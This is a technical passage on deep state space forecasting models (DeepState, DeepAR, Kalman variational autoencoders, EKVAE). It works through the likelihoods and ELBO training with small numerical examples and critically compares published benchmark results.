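*Deep State Space Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Rangapuram, Seeger and colleagues, 2018) keeps the linear Gaussian state space model, with its named level and seasonal effects, and uses an LSTM to set its parameters. This hybrid, usually called DeepState, came out of Amazon a year after DeepAR. A mass-conserving network instead starts as an LSTM, and physical rules then restrict its cells.

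Maximum likelihood normally fits a state space model to one series at a time, and a product with two weeks of sales has too little data to estimate Q, R and seven weekday effects reliably. DeepAR avoids this problem by pooling data from thousands of products, but it gives up the latent state. Rangapuram and colleagues wanted to pool data and keep the latent state, so that they could forecast products with short histories.

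### From covariates to a likelihood

In DeepState, every series has its own linear model, whose parameters can change from one day to the next:

$$z_t = A_t z_{t-1} + g_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t z_t + b_t + \sigma_t \varepsilon_t$$

Here $u_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ are standard normal, so the process noise has variance $Q_t = g_t g_t^\top$ and the observation noise has variance $R_t = \sigma_t^2$. The offset $b_t$ moves the forecast directly, for example during a promotion. (The original reads $y_t$ from the previous day's state, which only shifts the index.)

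An LSTM reads the covariates of a series, such as the day of the week, the price and a label for the series, and produces a hidden vector for each day. A final layer turns each hidden vector into that day's parameters, using functions that keep the standard deviations positive. The Kalman filter then runs over the recorded sales with these parameters and returns the log-likelihood, the same sum of one-step terms used to fit Q and R in a classical model. Because the filter consists of matrix operations, automatic differentiation can compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the LSTM's weights, and gradient descent then adjusts them. All the series share one set of weights, so training maximises the total log-likelihood across all of them.

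The forecaster usually fixes $A_t$ and $C_t$ in advance by choosing the components of the state. A model with day-of-week effects has seven state entries, one per day, and $C_t$ selects today's. For hourly data, Rangapuram and colleagues use 31 state entries, 24 for hour of day and 7 for day of week. The network then supplies the noise strengths, the offset, and the mean and variance of the starting state.

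Take the milk shop on a public holiday. The predicted level is 10 crates with variance 2, R is 2, and the shop sells 14. The day's term in the log-likelihood is −3.61, and its derivative with respect to R is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{e_t^2}{F_t^2} - \frac{1}{F_t}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{16}{16} - \frac{1}{4}\right) = 0.375$$

leaving aside R's effect on later days. The derivative is positive, so this day pushes the LSTM's weights towards a larger R whenever the covariates mark a holiday. If holidays are erratic in other shops too, training might settle on R = 14. The forecast variance is then 16, the day's term is −2.81, and the gain is 0.125 instead of 0.5, so the level rises only to 10.5. An ordinary LSTM could get a similar result by keeping its input gate nearly shut on holidays. In DeepState, the same adjustment appears as a variance in crates squared, which the shopkeeper can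 read and overrule.

To forecast, the filter runs up to the last recorded day, and the LSTM takes the covariates for the days ahead. Together they give a joint normal distribution over the forecast horizon, so the quantiles of a weekly total follow from a formula. With the constant values used earlier (a level of 12 with variance 1, Q = 1 and R = 2), the total for the next seven days has a mean of 84 crates and a standard deviation of 14.2. Treating the days as independent and adding their variances would give a standard deviation of 7, which is too low because an error in the level carries over from each day to the next.

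### Past sales enter only through the filter

DeepAR's network takes yesterday's sales as an input, whereas DeepState's LSTM receives only covariates. After training, recent sales affect DeepState's forecast only through the filter's estimate of the state, which Rangapuram and colleagues call a key feature. An unusual observation therefore doesn't enter the network, and the filter's gain scales its effect on the state estimate. When a day's sales are missing, the filter skips the update as usual, the likelihood loses one term, and the LSTM's inputs remain complete.

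Sampling also takes less computation in DeepState than in DeepAR. For 200 possible paths over ten days, DeepAR runs its network 2,000 times, since each path feeds different sales back in. DeepState runs its LSTM ten times and then draws all 200 paths from the linear model. Because its forecasts never become inputs to the network, small errors can't compound through that feedback as they can in DeepAR, though a wrong trend in the state would still carry forward.

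However, the parameters cannot respond to the data. If a competitor closes and the shop's sales become erratic, DeepAR can widen its intervals within days. In DeepState, neither the gain nor the forecast variance changes unless a covariate records the closure or someone retrains the model. The plain Kalman filter has the same weakness.

### Recovering known parameters

A model with interpretable parameters should recover their values from synthetic data, where the true values are known. Rangapuram and colleagues generated five groups of daily series from a day-of-week model. The groups had different starting states and process noise but the same observation noise. They trained DeepState on the first four weeks of each series, with the group's label as an input, using 20, 40 or 140 series per group.

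The estimates improved as the number of series grew. DeepState recovered the seven starting weekday means exactly. The observation noise and the standard deviation of the starting state were the hardest to recover, and that standard deviation converged to a constant value in every case. Four weeks contain only four observations of each weekday, which probably makes it hard to separate a real change in Tuesday's demand from noise.

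This was the easiest possible setting, because the fitted model had the same structure as the one that generated the data. Even here, DeepState estimated the means better than the variances, including R, which determine the gain and the width of the intervals.

### Two to four weeks of history

For real data, Rangapuram and colleagues used the hourly electricity consumption of 370 customers and the hourly occupancy of 963 motorway lanes around San Francisco. They trained each model on two, three or four weeks of data and forecast the following seven days. The classical methods in the comparison were ARIMA, a family of linear models that forecast from past values and past errors, and exponential smoothing with automatically chosen components.

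The scores are normalised quantile losses, calculated as twice the summed quantile loss divided by the sum of the absolute observations. At the median, this equals the total absolute error divided by that sum, so 0.087 means an error of 8.7%. Each cell gives the loss at the median, then at the 0.9 quantile.

| Data and model | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity: ARIMA | 0.283 / 0.109 | 0.291 / 0.112 | 0.300 / 0.110 |
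| Electricity: exponential smoothing | 0.121 / 0.101 | 0.130 / 0.110 | 0.130 / 0.110 |
| Electricity: DeepAR | 0.153 / 0.147 | 0.147 / 0.132 | 0.125 / 0.080 |
| Electricity: DeepState | 0.087 / 0.050 | 0.085 / 0.052 | 0.085 / 0.057 |
| Traffic: ARIMA | 0.492 / 0.280 | 0.492 / 0.289 | 0.501 / 0.298 |
| Traffic: exponential smoothing | 0.621 / 0.650 | 0.509 / 0.529 | 0.532 / 0.600 |
| Traffic: DeepAR | 0.177 / 0.153 | 0.126 / 0.096 | 0.219 / 0.138 |
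| Traffic: DeepState | 0.168 / 0.117 | 0.170 / 0.113 | 0.168 / 0.114 |

DeepState's scores hardly change with the length of the history. Its state already has components for the hour and the weekday, so two weeks of data are enough to estimate them, whereas DeepAR has to learn from the data that a daily cycle exists. Consistent with this, DeepAR improves steadily with more history on the electricity dataset. The classical models also have seasonal terms but do much worse than DeepState, and Rangapuram and colleagues suggest this is because these models cannot learn patterns shared across series.

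DeepAR's traffic results are harder to explain. It beats DeepState with three weeks of history, but its error rises from 0.126 to 0.219 with four. An extra week of data should not make it that much worse, so some of the differences in the table probably reflect a particular training run or test week. The choice of test week can matter a lot. Vuong (2024), in *Analytically Tractable Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks with Structural Health Monitoring Applications*, ran a standard LSTM on the same electricity data and found a median loss of 0.077 for a week in early September 2014 and 0.159 for the week beginning on Christmas Day, even though the LSTM had more training data for the second.

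### Where DeepState fell behind

In a further test on the same data, the models forecast one day at a time for seven days, receiving each day's observations before forecasting the next. DeepAR did slightly better, with a median loss of 0.075 on electricity and 0.161 on traffic, against 0.083 and 0.167 for DeepState. The gap was wider for the 0.9 quantile on electricity, at 0.040 against 0.056. Rangapuram and colleagues remark that DeepAR tends to do well at short horizons. That fits the design, because the latest observations are most useful for predicting the next day, and DeepAR's network can use them in any way it learns, while DeepState can use them only to correct a linear state.

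They also tested four collections of business and tourism series. DeepState had the lowest losses on hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition and on quarterly tourism. On monthly demand for car parts, DeepAR had a lower loss than DeepState at the median but a higher one at the 0.9 quantile. On monthly tourism, with forecasts up to 24 months ahead, DeepState was the worst of the four models. Its loss at the median was 0.138, against 0.093 for exponential smoothing, 0.100 for ARIMA and 0.107 for DeepAR. A lack of suitable structure probably doesn't explain this result, because DeepState's state had a trend and monthly seasonal effects, much like the exponential smoothing model that beat it.

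Vuong later reran these models with public software, using the same network size for both and averaging three runs, and the ranking changed. DeepAR had the lower median loss on both tourism datasets. On the quarterly data, its loss fell from the published 0.110 to 0.076, while DeepState's rose from 0.098 to 0.146. On the monthly data, DeepState improved to 0.106, but DeepAR reached 0.097. On the M4 hourly series, where the original results had DeepState far ahead, the two were nearly equal at 0.054 and 0.053. DeepState's advantage with very short histories is still plausible, but its published lead on these longer series depended heavily on the implementation.

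### Six thousand online shops

Amazon built both models for sales forecasting, and Jung, Kwak and colleagues (2020) tested them independently on that task in *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting*. Their data were 1,725 days of sales from 6,032 shops on an e-commerce site. They kept only shops with no zero-sales days since the start of 2019, to make the series as predictable as possible. By their measure, the series were still harder to forecast than the traffic and electricity data.

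Jung and colleagues tested each model's seven-day forecasts on ten separate weeks and tried up to 72 settings per model. In DeepAR and DeepState they replaced the LSTM with a gated recurrent unit, which did slightly better in DeepAR. The other models included linear regression on recent sales and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network without memory that takes a window of past sales as input. Prophet, a third probabilistic model, adds a trend curve to seasonal curves.

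| Model | RMSE | Mean percentage error | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 72.2 ± 12.6 | 26.7% ± 1.5 | none |
| Linear regression | 73.2 ± 13.6 | 30.0% ± 1.0 | none |
| DeepAR | 76.7 ± 17.9 | 28.4% ± 2.2 | 0.132 ± 0.026 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 79.1 ± 17.5 | 31.8% ± 1.7 | 0.165 ± 0.033 |
| DeepState | 79.1 ± 15.8 | 31.4% ± 3.0 | 0.152 ± 0.020 |
| Moving average | 79.3 ± 13.8 | 34.8% ± 1.5 | none |
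| Prophet | 82.2 ± 17.6 | 41.5% ± 1.8 | 0.194 ± 0.027 |

RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error, and the quantile loss averages the normalised losses at the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. The ± values are standard deviations across the test weeks.

The MLP and linear regression had lower RMSE than every probabilistic model, and DeepState did about as well as an average of the last few days. But the spread in RMSE across weeks is roughly twice the difference between the MLP and DeepState. Much of that spread may cancel when two models are compared week by week, because all the models were tested on the same weeks and a week with a big sale is hard to forecast for all of them. Without those weekly differences, the RMSE ranking is weak evidence. RMSE also gives most weight to the largest shops. The percentage error weights all shops equally and varies less, and the MLP's 4.7-point lead over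 DeepState on this measure is larger than the spread of either model. Linear regression has a higher percentage error than DeepAR.

DeepAR had the best quantile loss, followed by DeepState. The MLP and the regression have no entry because they produce only point forecasts. A shop that needs to know how much stock will cover demand nine days in ten can't use those forecasts without another method to estimate the uncertainty.

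Jung and colleagues blame DeepState's results mainly on its inputs. The network receives only the covariates, which here were the shop's label, the day of the week and the day of the month. It had no information about promotions or changes in a shop's popularity, so it had no basis for adjusting the parameters to them. They conclude that DeepState may work well only where the system is fairly well known and not too volatile, as with traffic and electricity. The explanation is plausible, but the filter does receive the sales and can follow a rising level without help from the network. However, the network can't raise the gain when the level starts to move quickly. Jung and colleagues did not include a version that also fed past sales to the network, which would have tested their explanation directly.

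### Freeing the transition

DeepState usually fixes its transition and observation rules to represent a level, a trend and weekday effects. Jung and colleagues compared this with a version in which the network supplies both rules and the state still has eight entries. They expected the extra freedom to help.

Instead, the average RMSE rose from 93.8 to 141.8, and the average quantile loss from 0.200 to 0.338. Both versions' averages are worse than DeepState's best result because they cover many settings, including poor ones. The standard deviation across settings also rose, from 11.5 to 131.8 for RMSE. This is nearly as large as the mean, which suggests that some settings failed badly while others did not.

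Jung and colleagues suspect overfitting and a lack of identifiability, since many combinations of transition and observation rules give the same distribution of sales. Non-identifiability alone need not harm a forecast, because equivalent settings forecast equally well, but it can make training unstable. DeepState was fragile in other ways too. When the sales were not rescaled, its average RMSE was 150.9, against 94.1 for DeepAR, and the filter's matrix calculations sometimes failed. For these data, the fixed structure usefully restrained the network, as well as making the parameters readable.

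### A network for the seasonal pattern only

In *Coupling LSTM neural networks and state-space models through analytically tractable inference* (2025), Vuong, Nguyen and Goulet instead use an LSTM to supply one entry of the state itself, the recurring pattern, while a linear transition models the level and trend. Each observation is the sum of the level, the pattern and noise. Vuong's thesis gives the full method, which he developed to monitor dams and bridges.

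One of its experiments shows why the trend needs to be handled separately. A crack in a Canadian dam widened steadily for years, with a seasonal cycle on top. An LSTM trained on the raw measurements failed to continue the upward trend over a two-year test period. After Vuong subtracted a straight line from the data, the same kind of network forecast the cycle well. The hybrid is meant to separate the trend automatically as new data arrive.

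Every weight in this LSTM has a mean and a variance instead of a single value. The network can therefore output the pattern as a normal distribution, which a Kalman update can use directly. Suppose the milk shop's predicted level is 10 crates with variance 2, the network's Tuesday effect is +1 with variance 1, and the observation noise variance R is 1. The sales forecast is 11 with variance 4. If the shop sells 15, the error is 4, and the filter divides it in proportion to the variances. It raises the level by 2 and the Tuesday effect by 1, and attributes the remaining crate to noise.

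The method then uses the correction to the Tuesday effect to update the network's weights. Suppose the network has a single weight $w$, which is multiplied by a hidden value of 0.5 to give the effect. If $w$ has mean 2 and variance 4, the effect has mean +1 and variance 1. The covariance between $w$ and the effect is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Dividing this by the effect's variance gives 2, so the mean of $w$ moves 2 units for each unit of correction. The filter raised the effect from +1 to +2, so the mean of $w$ rises from 2 to 4, which gives the required effect of 0.5 × 4 = 2. The variance of $w$ falls from 4 to 3. The full method applies this step layer by layer, so the same kind of update fits both the weights and the latent state, without gradient descent.

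Unlike DeepState's network, this one receives information from past observations, through a window of its own earlier pattern values as corrected by the filter. This partly answers Jung and colleagues' objection, but it also brings back the feedback loop, because a forecast ten steps ahead uses the network's forecasts for the nine steps before it.

The "analytically tractable" method is still approximate, because it approximates the gate functions with straight lines and treats the gates as independent. It also assumes that errors in the predicted level and the predicted pattern are uncorrelated. Vuong checked the last assumption on six series by estimating the correlations through random sampling. The correlations averaged between 0.002 and 0.017, and including them hardly changed the likelihood of the test data.

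The thesis's comparison fits a separate model to each series. The hybrid's median loss was 0.073 on quarterly tourism, 0.102 on monthly tourism and 0.042 on the M4 hourly series. It beat the rerun of DeepState on all three, though only by a small margin on the monthly data. DeepAR was better on monthly tourism and slightly worse on quarterly. The M4 competition winner, which combines exponential smoothing with an LSTM, scored 0.039 on the hourly series. The hybrid's results are good for a method that doesn't pool data across series, since an LSTM with a 50-entry hidden state has 10,000 recurrent weights alone. The variance attached to each weight probably limits the overfitting that usually makes an LSTM a poor choice for a single series.

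The engineering data allow a comparison with state space models that experts built by hand. Lower squared error and higher log-likelihood are better.

| Series | Measure | Hand-built model | LSTM alone | Vuong's hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water seeping through a dam | Squared error | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| | Log-likelihood | −541.5 | none | −625.7 |
| Traffic load on a bridge | Squared error | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
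| | Log-likelihood | −617.0 | none | −649.0 |
| Displacement of a dam | Squared error | 3.34 | not tested | 3.48 |
| | Log-likelihood | −216.8 | none | −216.7 |

The hybrid's point forecasts are clearly better for the seepage and close to the hand-built model's for the other two series. Its log-likelihood is worse on the first two series, so its predicted distribution fit those outcomes less well, even where its point forecasts were more accurate. The hybrid mainly saves labour. For the dam's displacement, the hand-built model needed separate long-term and seasonal water-level terms and five moving averages of temperature, while the hybrid used recent water levels and temperatures directly. An engineer still gets a level in millimetres, with a variance, and can watch it for signs of permanent movement.

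### A Kalman structure without the variances

Some designs take over the filter's recursion and leave out its probabilities. Ben Amor and Ziel (2025), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting*, forecast the 24 hourly prices of the next day's German electricity auction by adding the outputs of three branches. One is a linear regression on past prices, expected demand, wind and solar output, fuel prices and the weekday. Another is a simple recurrent network. The third, which they call the Kalman filter branch, is a linear recurrence:

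$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t + b$$

They describe the layer as having a Kalman "structure", not as a fully probabilistic filter. It carries no covariance, and gradient descent sets $A$ and $B$ directly. A Kalman filter with a constant gain can be written in this form, but most layers of this form are not Kalman filters. In the local level model, the weights on the old level and the new observation always sum to 1. A layer without this constraint can learn weights of 0.7 and 0.6, which no choice of Q and R would produce. In the terms used earlier, the layer is related to the S4 layer and is not a state space model.

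The Kalman branch may not have used its memory. Ben Amor and Ziel tuned the number of past days fed to the recurrent branches, from one to seven, and the best setting was one day for every model. Unless the hidden vector persists from one forecast to the next, a recurrence over a single day has no earlier state to carry forward, and the Kalman branch becomes another linear regression.

Over three test years, from January 2022 to January 2025, with daily retraining, the combined model had an RMSE of 28.4 euros per megawatt-hour. This was 11% lower than the 31.9 of the best outside benchmark, a deep feed-forward network. The recurrent branch alone achieved more than half of that improvement, with an RMSE of 29.8. A simple average of a separately trained regression and recurrent network, with no Kalman branch, had an RMSE of 28.6, and its difference from the combined model was not statistically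 significant (p = 0.60). Joint training took about 10 hours, compared with 21 for the two separate models.

Joint training also changed the coefficients that were supposed to make the model interpretable. Ben Amor and Ziel start the regression branch from an ordinary least-squares fit and then train all three branches together. Averaged over five selected dates, the coefficient on wind power shrank from −0.511 to −0.094 (in standardised units), and the coefficient on expected demand shrank from 0.320 to 0.035. By the end of the test period, the wind coefficient had gone from −0.582 to −0.030. They attribute the shrinkage to the other branches capturing part of the effect. They regard the interpretation as intact because the main signs are mostly unchanged, with more wind still lowering the price.

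That explanation is probably right, but it means that −0.030 is no longer the effect of wind on the forecast price, because the other branches also receive the wind forecast and only the sum of the three has to fit the data. To find the full effect, a trader would have to change the wind input and rerun the whole model, as with any opaque network. Ben Amor and Ziel produce the intervals by replacing squared error with quantile loss and training the network to output the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles directly, rather than deriving them from the Kalman branch.

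## State models with learned nonlinear transitions

DeepState and Vuong's hybrid both move the level and trend linearly, which is why a Kalman update can run inside them. Many processes don't move that way. A pendulum speeds up by an amount that depends on its angle, and demand for a new product may grow quickly until most of its buyers have found it. A more general deep state space model therefore uses neural networks to give the mean $f$ and variance $\Sigma$ of the next state, and usually another network $g$, the decoder, to turn the state into an expected observation:

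$$z_t \sim N\big(f(z_{t-1}),\, \Sigma(z_{t-1})\big), \qquad y_t = g(z_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

With a nonlinear $f$, the Kalman equations no longer hold exactly. The filter describes the state by a mean and a variance, and these are a full description only while the distribution stays normal. Suppose tomorrow's level is $z^2/10$ and today's estimate is 10 crates with a standard deviation of 3. Moving the estimate through the transition gives 10, but the true average of $z^2/10$ is (100 + 9)/10 = 10.9, and the distribution has a long upper tail. The correct recursion replaces the matrix products with integrals:

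$$p(z_t \mid y_{1:t-1}) = \int p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\, p(z_{t-1} \mid y_{1:t-1})\, dz_{t-1}$$

$$p(z_t \mid y_{1:t}) \propto p(y_t \mid z_t)\, p(z_t \mid y_{1:t-1})$$

Lin and Michailidis note that these integrals rarely have a formula outside the linear Gaussian case and a few others. The extended Kalman filter, a long-established approximation, replaces $f$ with its tangent at the current estimate and then proceeds as usual. In the example, it would still predict 10. Particle filters instead carry a large set of weighted guesses. This is more flexible but requires a lot of computation, and it can work badly when the state has many entries. Deep learning methods usually train a second network, the encoder, to map the observations to an approximate distribution of the states.

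### The evidence lower bound

Write $y$ for the whole record, $z$ for the whole path of states and $q(z \mid y)$ for the encoder's distribution over paths. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the likelihood into an average over paths that the encoder proposes:

$$\log p(y) = \log \int p(y, z)\, dz = \log \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(y,z)}{q(z \mid y)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{p(y,z)}{q(z \mid y)}\right]$$

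The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It is lower than the log-likelihood by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $q$ and the true distribution of the states given the record. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical.

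In a state space model, $p(y,z)$ is a product of transitions and observation rules. Once the previous state is known, earlier observations add nothing about the current one, so the encoder needs only $z_{t-1}$ and the observations from $t$ onwards. Taking logarithms and grouping the factors by time step gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y_t \mid z_t)\big] \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, y_{t:T}) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

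where the first KL term compares the encoder's starting state with a starting distribution $p(z_1)$. The first sum is the reconstruction term, and it is high when the proposed states make the observations probable. The second is the KL term. As *Deep Bayesian Filtering for Nonlinear Structural System Identification* (2026) explains, it pulls the inferred states towards the learned transition.

The milk shop's day of 14 crates shows how the two trade off. The Kalman filter moved the level from 10 with variance 2 to 12 with variance 1, and the day's exact log-likelihood was −3.61. Three encoders, all with variance 1, give these values (rounded):

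| Encoder's mean for the level | Reconstruction term | KL divergence | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (exact) | −2.52 | 1.10 | −3.61 |
| 13 | −1.77 | 2.35 | −4.11 |
| 11 | −3.77 | 0.35 | −4.11 |

With the exact encoder, the ELBO equals the log-likelihood. With each of the other two, it is 0.5 lower, because one encoder follows the sales too closely and the other stays too close to the prediction. Since the gap is the same, the ELBO cannot be used to distinguish these two errors.

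Training adjusts both networks together. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each state. To sample a state, the program draws a random number from a standard normal distribution, multiplies it by the standard deviation, and adds the mean. Because the randomness comes from outside the network, gradients can pass through the sampled state to the encoder's weights.

### Where the recurrent memory sits

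Several well-known models share this objective but differ in what information a recurrent network carries between time steps. In the table, $h_t$ is the hidden vector of a recurrent network and $a_t$ is a short code for the observation.

| Model | Transition | Observation rule | Recurrent memory | Does the latent state alone carry the past? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Kalman Filter, Deep Markov Model | $p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})$ | $p(y_t \mid z_t)$ | In the encoder only | Yes |
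| Variational recurrent network | $p(z_t \mid h_{t-1})$ | $p(y_t \mid z_t, h_{t-1})$ | $h_t$ reads $h_{t-1}$, $y_t$ and $z_t$ | No |
| Stochastic recurrent network | $p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, h_t)$ | $p(y_t \mid z_t, h_t)$ | $h_t$ reads $h_{t-1}$ and $y_{t-1}$ | No |
| Kalman variational autoencoder | $p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, h_{t-1})$, linear in $z_{t-1}$ | $p(a_t \mid z_t, h_{t-1})$, linear in $z_t$, then $p(y_t \mid a_t)$ | $h_{t-1}$ reads $a_1$ to $a_{t-1}$ | No |

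Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag introduced the Deep Kalman Filter in 2015 and the Deep Markov Model in 2017. Neither contains a Kalman update, despite the name of the first. Both use the general model given at the start, and the 2017 version computes the mean of the next state as a gated blend of a linear and a nonlinear function, so some entries of the state can still evolve linearly. A recurrent network runs backwards over the observations to help the encoder, but it is not part of the transition. When the model forecasts, $z_t$ contains everything it retains from the past.

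The variational recurrent network of Chung and colleagues (2015) adds a random variable $z_t$ to a recurrent network at each step. This variable influences later steps only through $h_t$. The decoder also receives $h_{t-1}$, so its output depends on all past observations. Lin and Michailidis point out that this departs from the observation rule of a state space model. In the stochastic recurrent network of Fraccaro and colleagues (2016), $h_t$ depends on past observations but not on the random states, which form their own chain. Information about the past can therefore pass through either $h_t$ or the random states.

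The Kalman variational autoencoder, which Fraccaro and colleagues published in 2017, keeps its state space model linear and Gaussian. An encoder compresses each observation, such as a video frame, into a code $a_t$, and the state space model describes how the codes change. An LSTM receives the earlier codes and sets the weights for averaging a few learned matrices into the current transition matrix. For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on coefficients of 1 and 0.9 give a current coefficient of 0.97. Given the codes, the Kalman filter is exact. Unlike DeepState's LSTM, which receives only covariates, this one receives the codes and can store information about the past in its own state.

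Lin and Michailidis also cover continuous-time versions. A latent neural ODE learns the state's rate of change instead of its next value, so it can handle observations at irregular times. It has no process noise, so the starting state determines the whole future path, and the KL term covers only that starting state.

### A high bound with an unused state

Suppose the decoder of a variational recurrent network predicts from $h_{t-1}$ and ignores $z_t$. The encoder can then copy the transition's distribution, the KL term is zero, and the ELBO becomes

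$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})$$

which is the log-likelihood of an ordinary recurrent forecaster such as DeepAR. The bound is even exact, because a state with no effect on the observations has nothing to infer. To be worth using, the state must improve the reconstruction by more than its KL cost, and a strong recurrent path leaves it little to improve. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

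A model without the recurrent path can also fail to learn the dynamics. In the Deep Kalman Filter, the reconstruction term uses states drawn from the encoder, which takes the observations as input. As Lin and Michailidis note, the transition enters the loss only through the KL term. A model can therefore reconstruct every observation well and still have an imprecise transition. In the deep variational Bayes filter of Karl and colleagues (2017), the encoder instead outputs the random inputs to the transition, which then computes the state passed to the decoder. Reconstruction errors therefore also train the transition. A linear decoder, as in the model of Wu, Matteson and Wells, also constrains the model, though proofs of identifiability need further assumptions.

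### *Latent Matters*: constraining the reconstruction

*Latent Matters* (Klushyn, Kurle and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2021) measured how poorly the bound can reflect the quality of the learned dynamics. Its main test used 500 simulated sequences of a moving pendulum, each with 15 images of 16 × 16 pixels. One image shows the pendulum's angle, but at least two are needed to determine its velocity. A state must contain both angle and velocity to be sufficient for forecasting.

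They call the negative of the reconstruction term the distortion, $D$, and the KL term the rate, $R_{\mathrm{KL}}$ here, to keep it apart from the observation noise. The ELBO is minus their sum, so different mixtures can give the same value, like the encoders with means of 11 and 13 in the milk shop. Modellers often try to steer the mixture by annealing, which multiplies the rate by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 on a preset schedule. Klushyn and colleagues instead minimise the rate subject to a limit $D_0$ on the distortion:

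$$\min \; R_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda\,(D - D_0)$$

The multiplier λ rises while the reconstruction misses its target, and moves back towards 1 once the target is met. At λ = 1, the objective is the negative of the ordinary bound, up to a constant. $D_0$ is set to 0.9 times the best distortion that ordinary training reaches, which is a slightly looser target because the distortion is negative in these experiments. Training could not meet a limit 15% stricter than that, and the learned velocity became much worse.

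Training begins with the encoder and decoder alone, and the transition is included only after the reconstruction meets the limit. On the pendulum, the model first learned the angle and then the velocity. This order makes sense because the angle alone doesn't show which way the pendulum is swinging, and the transition needs that information to lower the rate further.

Klushyn and colleagues also learn the starting distribution, by passing normal noise through a network. Most models instead draw $z_1$ from a standard normal distribution, but training windows cut from long records can start in almost any state, and the pendulum's possible states form something like the surface of a barrel. Most draws from a normal distribution fall off that surface, where the transition has not been trained, so it handles them badly.

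Their own model, the extended Kalman variational autoencoder (EKVAE), removes the LSTM from the transition. Leaving out external controls, its equations are

$$z_t = F(z_{t-1})\, z_{t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad F(z) = \sum_m \alpha_m(z)\, F_m, \qquad a_t = H z_t + \text{noise}$$

The $F_m$ are learned matrices, and a small network computes the weights $\alpha_m$ from the current state. The Kalman variational autoencoder mixes matrices in a similar way, but its weights come from an LSTM. The EKVAE has no other memory, so its state has to hold information about the past. The prediction step evaluates $F$ at the current mean $m$, then moves the mean to $F(m)m$ and the variance $P$ to $FPF^\top + Q$. The usual Kalman update then corrects both with the code $a_t$. This is an approximation because the transition is only locally linear. $H$ is fixed so that it copies the first entries of $z_t$ into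 $a_t$, which reserves those entries for features visible in one image and leaves the rest for motion.

To see what each state contained, Klushyn and colleagues regressed the true angle and velocity on it, as in a linear probe. For the EKVAE, the regression had only three inputs, so a high R² is harder to get by chance than with the 64 cells of an LSTM. They also inferred the first state from five images and forecast the whole sequence from it. The smoother versions of the models, whose encoders also use later images, gave these results:

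| Model | Training | Test ELBO | R² for angle | R² for velocity | Squared forecast error (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Kalman | Annealing | 804.0 | 0.330 | 0.040 | 212 |
| Deep Kalman | Constrained | 804.1 | 0.912 | 0.962 | 23.6 |
| Deep Kalman | Constrained, learned start | 804.7 | 0.973 | 0.990 | 17.3 |
| Deep variational Bayes | Annealing | 803.1 | 0.795 | 0.237 | 46.7 |
| Deep variational Bayes | Constrained | 803.8 | 0.985 | 0.980 | 9.41 |
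| Deep variational Bayes | Constrained, learned start | 804.3 | 0.992 | 0.989 | 5.63 |
| EKVAE | Annealing | 804.2 | 0.687 | 0.339 | 19.4 |
| EKVAE | Constrained | 805.9 | 0.957 | 0.991 | 3.53 |
| EKVAE | Constrained, learned start | 807.3 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 1.99 |

The first two rows differ by 0.1 in the ELBO but by a factor of nine in forecast error. The ELBO can even rank a worse model higher. The annealed Deep Kalman model's state contains almost no information about the velocity, yet its ELBO is 804.0, against 803.8 for the constrained variational Bayes model. The annealed EKVAE also did poorly, so removing the LSTM without also changing the training was not enough.

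The Kalman variational autoencoder failed in a different way. Even with constrained training and a learned start, its state had an R² of 0.989 for the angle but only 0.043 for the velocity. To find out where the model stored the velocity, Klushyn and colleagues forecast from two starting points. From the fifth image, with the LSTM's memory of all five, the squared error was 4.24 × 10⁻⁴. From the first image it was 28.7 × 10⁻⁴, although the state there had been corrected using all five images. That correction changes $z_1$ but not the LSTM's memory, which at that point covers only the first image. The velocity was therefore stored in the LSTM. They found the same pattern in the recurrent state space model, a design from robot planning in which the next state depends on the past only through an LSTM.

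This may do little harm if the model is only used to forecast forwards, since the error from the fifth image was fairly small. It matters more to someone who wants to read the state. The filter is exact given the codes, but its state doesn't include velocity, so its variance can't give the velocity's uncertainty.

The results also held for a simulated two-jointed robot arm. With joint angles as observations, the EKVAE's squared error was 0.21 × 10⁻⁴, against 2.75 × 10⁻⁴ for the constrained variational Bayes model and 3.52 × 10⁻⁴ for the Deep Kalman model. With colour images as observations, its state predicted both angles and both velocities with an R² of at least 0.98. With annealing, the R² values for the second joint were below 0.1. The regression that exposed the failures was possible because all of these are clean mechanical systems whose true state the simulator records.

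### A comparison with DeepAR

Evidence from ordinary forecasting data is thinner. Li, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Deep State Space Model for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, a paper that dates from 2019, tested a model with the same structure as the stochastic recurrent network:

$$h_t = \text{GRU}(h_{t-1}, y_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim N\big(\mu(z_{t-1}, h_t),\, \Sigma(z_{t-1}, h_t)\big), \qquad y_t \sim p(y_t \mid z_t, h_t, x_t)$$

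GRU is the gated recurrent unit, $x_t$ holds the covariates, and the random state has 10 entries. The data were the electricity and traffic series on which Rangapuram and colleagues tested DeepState. Unlike in their tests, training used the full history except the last four weeks, which were forecast one week at a time. The score is the continuous ranked probability score, which equals twice the quantile loss averaged over all quantiles. For a point forecast, it is the absolute error.

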